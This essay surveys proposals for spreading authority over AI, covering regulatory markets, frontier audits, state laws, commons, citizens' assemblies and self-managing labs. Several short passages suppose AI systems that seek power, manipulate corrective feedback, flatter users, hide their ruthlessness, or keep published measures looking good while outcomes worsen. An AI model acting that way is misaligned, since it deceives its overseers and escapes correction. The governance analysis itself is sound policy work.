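Leibo and colleagues take the image of the quilt from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a large, many-coloured one. In their use of it, the stitches stand for courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise. Someone who loses a lawsuit may accept the ruling because they accept the court, while still disagreeing with the other side. Leibo and colleagues would therefore ask how people who disagree can live together, instead of how to align AI with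 human values, which assumes there is one set of them.

In practice this means fitting AI to its setting. A mildly offensive joke may be welcome from a program that helps comedians but out of place in a company's technical support. If one system has to serve both, its designers will make it bland enough for technical support, however capable it is. Leibo and colleagues propose giving AI systems much more information about where they are working and for whom. Communities could adjust the norms of the systems they use, and the systems would keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would each make some of the decisions.

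Some proponents of widely held AI treat an AI that seeks power much as they would treat a person or faction that did. They think it may be hopeless to remove the desire for power from every agent, so it makes more sense to build institutions that no single agent or coalition can dominate. This approach depends heavily on those institutions. For an AI clever enough to manipulate the feedback meant to correct it, they call for decentralised feedback that grows stronger under attack, but they don't explain how to build it.

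Their point about collective action is more immediately useful, and it applies to plans such as MAGIC. Nearly everyone can endorse preventing human extinction as a slogan, but people will disagree about which sacrifices a concrete plan should require, who should make them and whose idea of a good future it should protect. States may refuse to go first, or leave the burden to others once the plan is running. A safety regime that treats these disagreements as errors is likely to lose the cooperation it needs.

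An example from Leibo and colleagues, school desegregation in the United States, shows the limits of the quilt. Opponents obeyed a ruling they disliked because the federal government enforced it, not because local communities had worked out a settlement themselves. Communities that can customise AI could likewise use it against their own minorities. Leibo and colleagues accept that customisation should respect the wider society's constraints, but somebody still has to set and enforce them.

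Disagreement matters more as people ask AI to do more for them. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call most existing alignment work "negative" because it aims to stop models from doing harm. They picture a model's possible behaviour as a landscape with pits in it. Safety training pushes the model away from the pits and onto a wide plain, where it does nothing terrible but has no particular direction. A model trained this way may follow every rule and still flatter its users. They would like developers to also train models to support human flourishing, including health, a sense of purpose, good character and close relationships.

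A single authority could plausibly list the harms AI should avoid, because people with very different values can agree that a model shouldn't help make nerve gas. It would be harder for that authority to list what makes a life good. Under centralised alignment, a company or ministry would choose the goals, and its models would nudge users towards them. More than a billion people already use AI systems directly each month, so this would be paternalism on an enormous scale. Laukkonen and colleagues prefer polycentric alignment, in which people and communities choose the goals and many legitimate bodies oversee the results. One person might pick a system that only follows instructions. Another might consent to more guidance and ask for a system that holds them to their long-term plans.

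Respect for disagreement suggests common prohibitions on the worst harms and wide choice about everything else. It doesn't determine how many labs there should be. One company could offer thousands of customised versions of its model, but it could also withdraw them all at once. The public constitutions that some reformers want for AI would face the same problem. To justify having many developers, a pluralist also needs the argument about power.

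The people making these arguments overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Sébastien Krier of Google DeepMind co-wrote both papers. Naam also cites Krier's observation that people from totalitarian countries tend to fear the concentration of power over AI much more than its spread.

### Surviving misuse and accidents

Naam also argues for broad access on grounds of defence. Hospitals, utilities and small companies have to protect their own systems, and he thinks giving them capable AI is the best way to help them do it. He would also like developers to test each other's models. When asked about people who misuse open models, he replies that every technology has caused damage and that the proposed remedies risk totalitarian control. He thinks several labs that keep their weights private are already much safer than one lab, and that models with open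 weights add further protection.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reach a similar conclusion without relying on the fear of tyranny in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces their new research organisation, STABL. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may soon make drug discovery much faster, for instance, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find better ways to test drugs. They criticise both people who ignore such bottlenecks and people who want to keep every existing institution as it is. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species.

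Advocates of widely held AI favour many kinds of defence against AI risks besides aligning the models. They say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Even a lab that does everything right may not protect a hospital from a model that someone else built. Backups, secure software and good disease surveillance protect people whatever the source of the attack.

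Institutions take time to build, so much depends on how fast AI progresses. If AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, institutions might have only months to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. But Kapoor and colleagues report rapid progress wherever success is easy to verify, and they expect models to keep improving quickly, so that result may not hold for long.

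Slow organisations are also poor at defending themselves. A hospital that needs three years to adopt a diagnostic tool may need as long to replace vulnerable software, while a criminal can use the same AI model without waiting for approval. Whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between computer networks and biology.

### Wanting many developers and expecting them

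Kapoor and colleagues forecast that highly capable models will remain widely available. If strong models will spread whatever governments do, society needs defences that work after they have spread. Even someone who regrets the forecast can draw this conclusion from it.

Naam thinks AI is likely to spread across many developers, and he separately argues that this is good. According to the interview, he sees no natural monopoly in AI because language models lack the network effects that tied people to one operating system, and switching models can cost almost nothing. A reader who commented on his July essay agreed that there would probably be many models but did not find this reassuring, and asked him to imagine a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

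The two claims call for different action. If plurality is inevitable, a worldwide cap on computing power will fail, and nobody needs to campaign for more developers. If it is desirable but fragile, its supporters need competition law, access to chips and perhaps public money. The cost of training suggests that it is fragile at the frontier. Very few organisations could pay for a training run as expensive as the one MacAskill expects, and customers' ability to switch easily between existing labs does not create new ones. Older and smaller models could remain plentiful, so a claim that "AI" will be widely available may not apply to the most powerful systems.

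### What competition rewards

Many developers would compete with one another, and competition may not favour the ones that care about people. In a world with a dozen AI systems, each far more capable than any human, some might spend part of their resources on looking after people while others put everything into growth. The second group would gain a little each year, attract more investment and buy more computing power, until it controlled nearly everything. A rule that every system must provide for some humans would not help much, because the most competitive systems would comply using as few resources as possible. A system could also hide how ruthless it had become more easily than others could find out.

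A manager lets an AI draft the budget, and later approve it, because a rival firm does so and saves money. Once most managers have made most of these choices, people no longer decide much that matters, without anyone having to plan it. Labs that skip precautions to get ahead of their rivals act on the same incentive, but the pressure to hand decisions to AI continues indefinitely after everyone has built advanced AI. Checks and balances among people also work partly because nobody is a thousand times more capable than the people meant to check them.

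Some pluralists draw on biology, where rivals sometimes merge. The ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria that came to live inside larger cells, to the benefit of both. People and AI might combine in a similar way if the basic unit were the community rather than the individual or company. Each community would have a steward, a limited AI that looks after only the relationships within that group and doesn't try to expand. Groups would take their conflicts one level up, as in Ostrom's nested institutions, although Cox and colleagues found less support for nesting than for Ostrom's other principles. Communities would first learn to control simpler systems, such as the algorithms that recommend videos and news. They would also publish local measures of things like polarisation, so that everyone could see when a system was departing from what people wanted.

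A sceptic can point out that a mitochondrion doesn't control where the cell goes. A steward that stays small may lose to one that seeks to grow, and may earn less for its owners. A very capable system could also learn to keep the published measures looking good while what they are supposed to measure gets worse.

Pluralists can cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as a case in which governments changed what was profitable. They agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and set deadlines before substitutes were commercially ready on a large scale, which gave companies a reason to develop them. But those chemicals were a small part of the economy, and it is hard to find a precedent for restraining a technology with as much economic and military value as AI.

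The novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a happier version of this world in his Culture books, where many immensely powerful artificial Minds live alongside humans and treat them well. The Minds share a commitment to the welfare of living things, and if one turned cruel the others would unite to stop it. A community of stewards would similarly need a body that could detect and punish any steward that broke the rules, and get everyone to hold back if the next step looked too dangerous. Pluralists would want this body to grow out of cooperation between communities and to do little beyond preventing disaster. It would still be a central authority with the final say on a few matters, and it would have to be in place before the ruthless systems were strong enough to resist it.

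### Firms, voters and ministers

In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Anton Leicht doubts that this programme will easily find the allies it needs. He thinks earlier safety campaigners, who wanted a few well-aligned systems under firm control, failed because companies wanted to release models quickly and both governments and customers wanted models that obeyed. The newer reformers accept a messier world of many systems. Among them, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine want AI that makes workers more capable instead of replacing them, and Saffron Huang and Sam Manning want to prepare people for AI's economic effects before they arrive.

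Leicht is sympathetic to these proposals but concedes that they are not a plan against catastrophe in the way reliable alignment would be. But many accounts of AI disaster involve political institutions breaking down at some point, so keeping those institutions healthy should help prevent such a disaster.

The first obstacle is that labs expect to earn the most from systems that work without people. Leicht notes that human players working with chess programs could beat programs playing alone for only a short time. Once a person adds cost but no value, an employer has good reason to remove them. Selling complete AI employees also protects a lab from its rivals, because a customer that has reorganised its work around one system will find it expensive to switch.

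This conflicts with Naam's view that switching can cost almost nothing, though both may be right about different products. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can easily use another one next time, but a company that has handed its accounts department to one lab's agents can't switch so easily. The argument that AI has no natural monopoly weakens as more business shifts to agents of that kind.

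Public support is also uncertain. People have to accept the unpleasant idea that they might become economically useless before they will want AI that keeps them useful. Many may prefer an undemanding job that no longer serves any purpose, or a regular payment from the state. Leicht advises reformers to work through political parties and unions, avoid seeming close to the AI industry, and produce small successes early. Officials are familiar with ordinary regulation but have not been shown a decentralised AI economy.

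Governments like to have ways of controlling important technologies. According to Leicht, they have tolerated decentralised ones mostly when they realised too late how important those would become. His example is ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, over which the United States government tried with little success to regain control. Governments already know that AI matters, and the few companies building the strongest models already work closely with them. If Leicht is right, plurality at the frontier is far from inevitable, because both commercial and political pressures work against it.

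National security makes this harder. Leicht would like to separate civilian and military uses of AI, so that governments could keep control of the military uses while the civilian ones spread widely. But he suspects the best systems for both will be the same, since armies and companies both want to automate work and speed up research. Governments will then want to know whether a country that disperses its AI will fall behind a rival that concentrates it. Leicht thinks the reformers need a specific technical answer to that question, and that without one the security argument for concentration will prevail.

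## Designs for sharing authority over AI among many bodies

Sharing authority over AI among several bodies requires deciding what each body may do to a lab and who corrects its mistakes. Proposals range from private regulators that could penalise companies to citizens' panels that could only advise them. Most have not been put into practice, though American states have begun to write parts of them into law.

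### Private regulators with a public licence

In a regulatory market, government sets the required outcomes and licenses competing private regulators to achieve them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first circulated the idea in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) would divide the work this way because, they argue, legislators lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while the industry bodies that have this knowledge lack a democratic mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear.

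A government might set a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions for banks that use AI, or, for self-driving cars, a looser standard such as a reasonably low accident rate. A firm that wants to regulate banks would apply for a licence by showing that its methods meet the target. Every bank would then have to hire a licensed regulator, which could write rules, inspect, impose penalties or install software that samples transactions automatically. The government would audit the regulators. One regulator could hold licences in many countries and adapt its service to each, so governments wouldn't first have to agree on a global standard.

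This design is weak because companies choose their own regulators. Suppose five labs share three regulators, and one regulator insists on an extra month of tests before a release. A lab moves to a rival that asks for a week. If the strict regulator had only two customers, it loses half its income, and the other regulators will notice. This can happen without bribery, and everyone involved may believe that a week is enough. The labs also control much of what a regulator sees, and they can offer its best staff better-paid jobs.

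Clark and Hadfield answered part of this worry in an early version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Private regulators would compete on things like price and convenience rather than quality, because each would have to show that it achieved the outcomes the government set to get and keep its licence. A regulator that attracted customers by being lenient would miss its target and lose its licence, and its customers would have to find a stricter regulator.

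Judging regulators by results works well for harms that happen often, but poorly for rare catastrophes. If the limit is one fraudulent payment in 10,000 and a lax regulator lets through two, a check of a million payments will find about 200 frauds instead of 100. But suppose the government tolerates a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster per lab per year, and a captured regulator allows one in 100. With five labs over five years, that regulator would still have a 78 per cent chance of a spotless record, compared with 98 per cent for one that kept to the limit, so the government could not reliably tell them apart by results.

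A government would have to judge regulators by earlier signs, such as near misses, dangerous abilities that their tests overlooked, or whether a hired team could steal a lab's model weights. That takes much of the expertise that Hadfield and Clark hoped the market would provide. Revoking a licence is also difficult when few regulators hold one, because the labs that depended on the disgraced regulator would have to stop work or switch to another. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every case. Clark's employer would be one of the regulated companies, so who gets to choose the regulators deserves close scrutiny.

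No government has yet built a full regulatory market for AI. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) places the idea among market-based approaches that range from complete self-governance to government mandates with penalties. Independent audits are the closest of these approaches to being used on frontier labs.

### Auditing the labs

Miles Brundage, who proposed the CERN for AI, now also leads a campaign for outside audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors check labs' claims about safety and security, using the labs' unpublished information. Auditors would look at misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including its staff, its records of decisions and its use of computing power, because a model can cause harm inside a lab before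 it is released.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how thorough an audit is. At AAL-1, the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading labs to reach soon, the auditor has more access, relies less on the company's word and looks more broadly at the organisation. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

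A lab determined to hide a dangerous result could probably get through the audits available today. Audit findings also go out of date quickly, sometimes within days, so Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically once those conditions no longer hold. Slow-changing matters such as governance would get periodic reviews, while software would monitor the parts of a system that change daily.

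An auditor under this plan couldn't order a lab to do anything. Full reports would go to the lab's board and executives and sometimes to regulators, and the public would get a summary. A bad report would hurt the lab mainly by influencing others. An insurer might refuse cover, or a health service might buy from someone else. If an auditor did poor work, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could revoke its accreditation. The non-profit would be modelled on the board that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies, and government would have the final say on the non-profit's standards.

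In auditing, as in the regulatory market, companies may choose whoever will be most lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before people move between labs and audit firms, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. Some of the group work for organisations that would be natural candidates to do the audits, including METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate AI models.

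There is good experimental evidence that who chooses and pays auditors affects what they report. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The method isn't specific to factories, though a lab's precautions are harder to measure twice than smoke from a chimney.

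California's new laws make little use of that lesson. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to work out how it will designate, suspend or drop "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and a verifier may charge the company it assesses as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues a developer over harm, a court must treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not decisive.

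The companion law sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may do the audits needed for compliance with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill banned auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only bans them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. The state can remove auditors from the register for breaking the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

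SB 813 was originally much closer to Hadfield and Clark's design. According to a 2025 analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, private bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certification from any that fell short. The bodies' status as certifiers would have expired after three years, and the attorney general could have revoked it sooner. A later version included a state commission on AI standards, which legislators removed on 24 August 2026 along with plans for minimum safety standards. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, the Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed those cuts but still opposed the rest of the bill. It complained that verifiers need no minimum experience or track record, and that companies might feel obliged to buy a "voluntary" audit in case they ended up in court. OpenAI belongs to the alliance but supported both bills, as Xinhua's *California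 enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported.

California is the third state with a framework of this kind, after Connecticut and Virginia, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory. From January 2028, developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million a year must hire an independent auditor annually (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). They must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send it to the state. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, and $3 million for each later one.

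Each developer in Illinois will also write its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. The auditor will check that the developer has followed the law and its own framework, but this check is much less useful when the framework is weak than when the developer is careless. The state may charge large developers a shared fee to cover the cost of running the law. Legislators could use a similar levy to pay auditors, as the experimenters did in Gujarat, which could help make the auditors more independent.

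### Linking many specialised bodies

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Konstantinos Komaitis (2026), a specialist in Internet policy, replies to the Finnish-Norwegian call for control of frontier AI. He starts from the point that governments can't judge an auditor's work without experts of their own. He supports compulsory testing but has doubts about the new international institution that the signatories want to explore. He would rather build expertise in many places and connect it.

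His model is Internet governance. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes the technical standards that let networks communicate, regional registries manage the numbers that identify connected devices, and ICANN coordinates names and addresses. None of them runs the whole network. In 1988 the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program, disrupted much of the Internet, and the first response was chaotic. A new coordination centre followed, but it didn't take charge of security worldwide. Companies, industries and countries set up their own response teams, and in 1990 a forum began linking them so they could share what they learned.

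For AI, the equivalent would be a network of national and regional institutes that test models, investigate incidents and challenge companies' claims. Common standards would make their test results comparable, and accreditation would show which institutes could safely handle frontier systems. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a problem with a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. If one institute got something wrong, another could repeat the test and publish a different result, much as Polanyi's scientists corrected each other. Several governments already have such institutes.

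The comparison is less helpful on enforcement. Internet standards are largely self-enforcing because a network that ignores them can't exchange traffic with the rest, whereas a lab that turns away an evaluator can keep selling its model. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the Internet. His proposed network would give governments better reasons to act, but he leaves binding rules to them.

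Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, think the difficulty begins with how lawmakers classify AI. Lawmakers treat it as a product, a platform or a kind of infrastructure, and each analogy captures only some of its effects. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would count certain advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, because a system that screens job applicants or decides on loans has effects that people normally associate with an institution. This classification doesn't imply that the systems are conscious or deserve rights.

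The scheme also covers how five kinds of power move among the four actors: economic, physical, authoritative (making binding decisions), epistemic (influencing what people know) and narrative (influencing how people understand events). For example, a welfare office that lets a model decide claims hands over some of its authority, while the law still requires an official to give reasons. Someone using the scheme would see this gap and look for a check, such as a court that can demand those reasons. The wider aim is a federal system of constitutional checks and balances. It would also cover the design of AI systems, since regulators currently focus mostly on systems already in use.

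This is a helpful map, but somebody owns almost every one of these systems. Counting a lab and its model as separate actors could count the same power twice, or let the lab blame the model. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves warn that private law does not make clear who is responsible when a company's AI makes the decisions. The scheme is largely conceptual, and no government has adopted it. It also assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it has little to offer on China's labs.

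### Holding AI in common

Communities have tried commons-governed AI much more widely, though mostly on a small scale. Under commons governance, the people who produce or depend on a resource make the rules for it. Garrido-Merchán sorts existing examples by what people share (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, or energy) and by which of Ostrom's eight principles each example applies.

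The legal form of a data-sharing arrangement determines who makes the decisions. In a data trust, a trustee manages the data and has a duty to serve the people it describes. Members of a data cooperative own it together, as members of a credit union do. Federated learning trains one model on data held in many places, so a group of hospitals could build a shared system without handing over their patients' records. Researchers in the BigScience collaboration trained an openly licensed language model on public supercomputers.

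Members of such a group can change its bad rules and penalise or expel anyone who breaks the good ones, but they have no power over outsiders. A lab with its own data and chips doesn't need to join, and the cost of computing power keeps most communities from developing frontier models. BigScience depended on a grant of computer time, which left considerable power with whoever awarded it. Garrido-Merchán also warns of free riders who take without contributing, and of "openwashing", in which companies advertise a model as open while withholding much of what openness should include.

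### Asking the public

A lab can also let the public decide some of what its models should value. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in an experiment named Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. The organisers wanted to know what would happen if ordinary people wrote the list.

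The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the country's mix of ages, incomes and regions. Participants voted on proposed rules and added their own, using Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept the statements that had support in every opinion group, so one camp couldn't pass a rule by numbers alone. About half of the ideas in the resulting public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

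Researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people who compared their answers found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories. The experiment covered only one country and one small model. Anthropic's staff also had some influence over the result, because they merged similar statements and reworded them for training.

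In 2025, OpenAI consulted more than 1,000 people from several countries on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants ranked possible answers to contentious questions, and OpenAI compared their rankings with what the Model Spec implied. The two mostly agreed, and where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others alone. In both exercises, the company chose the questions and made the final decision. Participants could influence how a model talks about politics, but the company didn't ask them whether it should build a more powerful model.

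*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026) addresses that larger question. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, wrote the essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. They want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments. Organisers of such assemblies usually choose members by lottery, give them time and expert advice, and ask them for recommendations.

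Landemore and Tang compare the race between labs, and the one between the United States and China, to the "stag hunt" in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave and catch a hare alone, which is a smaller but certain meal. Because everyone prefers the stag, the hunters need to trust each other but don't need a ruler to force them to cooperate.

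A small loss of confidence can break up a stag hunt. Suppose the hunt needs all six hunters, and a share of the stag is worth twice as much as a hare. Waiting for the stag is then worthwhile only if the chance that the other five all stay is above 50 per cent. If a hunter thinks each of the others is 90 per cent likely to stay, independently of the rest, that chance is 59 per cent. If the figure for each hunter drops to 85 per cent, the chance that all five stay falls to 44 per cent, and a sensible hunter goes after the hare.

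In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would help labs check on each other. Landemore and Tang think this isn't enough, because evaluators who work for a lab and apply its own risk thresholds won't convince a rival, let alone a foreign government. Labs and states also need a witness they all believe, which the assembly would provide.

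The argument fails if governments value a lead in AI more than a shared slowdown. A government may do so if it expects the first country to build superintelligence to dominate the others, and then better information about its rivals won't persuade it to wait. Beijing and Washington would also have to believe that assembly members from the other country could speak freely. Even then, governments may disregard an assembly's proposals. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention without filtering them, but his government weakened or dropped many of them. No global assembly has yet had any say over the pace of AI.

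### Selling shares to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading control of AGI by having one or more companies develop it and sell shares to people, funds and governments all over the world. Governments would regulate the companies as usual but promise not to nationalise them. Foreign rivals who bought shares would have a stake in the companies' success and less reason to race against them or sabotage them. The plan also relies on property law, which courts and investors already understand, instead of an untested institution.

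Bostrom imagines three classes of shares, with one vote for each class A share, ten for each class B share and 1,000 for each class C share. Anyone could buy class A shares, while the others might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to key parties such as founders. He offers these numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely distributed, but the distribution would depend heavily on how many shares of each class were issued. If 90 of every 100 shares were class A, nine were class B and one was class C, the class C share would carry 85 per cent of the votes.

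The main objection is that shareholders aren't citizens. Citizens get one vote each in an election, but shareholders can get more votes by buying more shares, and the richest 1 per cent of people own almost half the world's wealth. Someone without savings would have no vote, even though they might lose their job or their life because of the company's product. Shareholders also profit if the company moves fast, while much of the risk falls on other people.

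Bostrom agrees that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternative is. An American government project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of humanity who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. It is roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership, and would be 0.96 for a project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else. Even Americans might have little real control over such a project. Harry Truman, though vice president, learned of the Manhattan Project only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. Bostrom adds that charities, pension funds and governments could buy shares on behalf of people who can't afford them.

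This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes a national project would represent the world, but it is less convincing about control. The figure for share ownership measures who has the money, and special voting shares could concentrate power much further. Fund managers would cast many of the remaining votes, as they do now. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies. The Gini coefficient also doesn't measure voters' power to remove a government for reasons unrelated to profit.

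Bostrom leaves the protection of people who aren't shareholders to governments, above all the one where the company is based. This host government could forbid a product or halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. Other governments could ban the company's products at home, put pressure on the host government or, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory. If progress became too fast for ordinary regulation, the host government might place its own representatives inside the company. Parts of this governance model already exist, since Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, although a few people hold the controlling stakes.

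### Who could stop a lab

The designs differ most in what happens when a developer refuses to listen.

| Design | Power over a developer that refuses | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | A lab that no licensed regulator would accept could not operate lawfully | Not in full |
| Compulsory audits in Illinois | Fines | First audits due from 2028 |
| Voluntary verification in California | None; the state can suspend verifiers | Rules due by 2028 |
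| Frontier AI auditing | None; a bad report may cost the lab customers or insurance | At the lowest level |
| Internet-style network | None of its own; governments may act on its findings | In part |
| Four societal actors | Depends on how a state divides power among them | No |
| Commons-governed AI | Can exclude members, but not restrain outsiders | Yes, mostly on a small scale |
| Public constitutions and consultations | None; the company decides | Yes, by Anthropic and OpenAI |
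| Citizens' assembly on AI's pace | Persuasion | No |
| Open global investment | The host government can halt development; shareholders can vote | In part |

Only the regulatory market and open global investment clearly include a power to stop a developer, and in both that power comes from the state. A private regulator's refusal may not be final, because the lab can try another regulator. Auditors, institutes and assemblies can find and publicise a danger, but someone with legal authority then has to act, perhaps within days. For the largest labs, that currently means an American court or government.

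Several bodies could share the power to stop AI training runs. Bostrom mentions a technical version, in which a set number of parties could together disable AI hardware remotely. How well such a system worked would depend largely on how many parties had to agree. Suppose five bodies each recognise a dangerous training run 80 per cent of the time and mistake a safe one for dangerous 10 per cent of the time. If any one of them can stop a run, they will catch almost every dangerous run but also block 41 per cent of safe ones, and the labs will soon lobby to abolish the system. If all five must agree, they will catch only about a third of dangerous runs. If three must agree, they will catch 94 per cent of dangerous runs and block fewer than one safe run in 100.

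Those figures are correct only if the five bodies make their mistakes independently, which requires separate experts, separate access to the model and separate funding. If all five rely on test results that the lab supplied, they will usually be wrong together, and adding a sixth body won't help.

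## Whether a lab can be run safely without central management

Outside bodies that oversee a lab rely on what the people inside it notice, record and report. In today's labs those people answer to managers, who answer to a chief executive. A self-managing lab would have no such chain of command.

Few people have proposed running an AI lab without central management, and most of the proposals are forum essays or comments on them. *How shifting feedback loops towards soulful ways of being is essential for aligned AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the founder of the start-up Flourish, argues that developers more in touch with nature, community and their own bodies would be better at aligning AGI. The post is partly an appeal for funding and includes no procedure for deciding whether to train a model. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* is more practical, but it aims to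 make AI companies serve the public interest, whereas self-management gives power to the staff. Judging the idea therefore means taking a design from another industry and considering how it would work in a lab.

### How a company decides without bosses

The best-known design for an organisation without central management comes from Frederic Laloux's *Reinventing Organizations* (2014). Laloux sorts organisations into colour-coded stages of human development, in which most large corporations are Orange and a few pioneers have reached Teal. According to the Reinventing Organizations Wiki's *Teal Paradigm and Organizations*, Teal organisations manage themselves, invite people to bring their whole personality to work, and follow a purpose of their own instead of their managers' plans. Only self-management directly affects who can stop a dangerous experiment.

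Most of these companies use some form of the "advice process", a name that comes from the American electricity company AES. Anyone may make any decision after asking for advice from the people it will seriously affect and from people who know the subject. According to the Reinventing Organizations Wiki's *Decision Making*, someone who notices a problem or an opportunity either takes it on or alerts a colleague better placed to do so. Whoever takes it on may ask for others' views before drafting a proposal, then seeks advice on it from experts and those affected, weighs their replies, decides, and tells everyone who gave advice. Bigger decisions need wider consultation, which can extend to the chief executive and the board. No adviser can block the decision, but a person who skips the consultation can be dismissed.

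Dennis Bakke, who co-founded and ran AES, liked to tell the story of Shazad Qasim, a newly hired financial analyst who wanted to go back to his native Pakistan to see whether AES could build a power station there. He asked Bakke, who was sceptical because AES had turned down a similar suggestion from American officials and thought the country too corrupt. Qasim went anyway, on his existing salary. Six months later he invited Bakke to meet the prime minister, and two and a half years later a $700 million plant was running. AES had put in $200 million, a decision that Qasim and other junior colleagues made after consulting Bakke and the board.

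Some companies give objectors more power by making decisions by consent. A proposal goes ahead unless someone raises a reasoned, substantial objection, in which case the proposer and the objector have to find a version they can both accept. Consent is easier to reach than consensus because people can dislike a proposal and still let it pass.

Holacracy, a system first developed at the software company Ternary, turns consent into formal rules. Each person holds one or more roles with written duties. Related roles form a circle, which sits inside a broader circle. Some hierarchy therefore remains, even though nobody has a boss in the usual sense. Circles change their roles in governance meetings, where a facilitator takes the group through a proposal, questions, reactions and objections in a fixed order. An objection counts only if the proposal would cause harm or move the group backwards.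 Preferring another idea isn't enough. Outside those meetings, people can act without consulting anyone, except in a "domain", an area that the circle has reserved for a particular person or role.

### A risky training run under the advice process

Suppose a researcher at a self-managing lab wants to train a model to find and exploit software flaws on its own. The run would use a third of the lab's chips for three weeks. She has to consult the teams that would lose computing time, the engineers who run the data centre, the security staff who would guard the finished model, and the people who test models for dangerous abilities. For a decision this large, she should also ask the chief executive and the board.

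Suppose the security staff tell the person planning a training run that they could not stop a capable thief from copying the model, and the chief executive agrees with them. She has asked the right people and considered what they said, so she may still start the run, and nobody inside the lab has the authority to stop her. Colleagues could complain that she ignored the process, but they would have to show that she failed to take the advice seriously, and disagreeing with it wouldn't prove that.

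Under consent decision-making, the security staff could delay a large training run. Under holacracy, whether anyone can block the run depends on whether the circle has made large training runs a domain. If it has, the holder of that domain can refuse permission. If it hasn't, the person planning the run can start it without asking anyone. Her colleagues can propose a change to her role at the next governance meeting, but the run may already be over by then.

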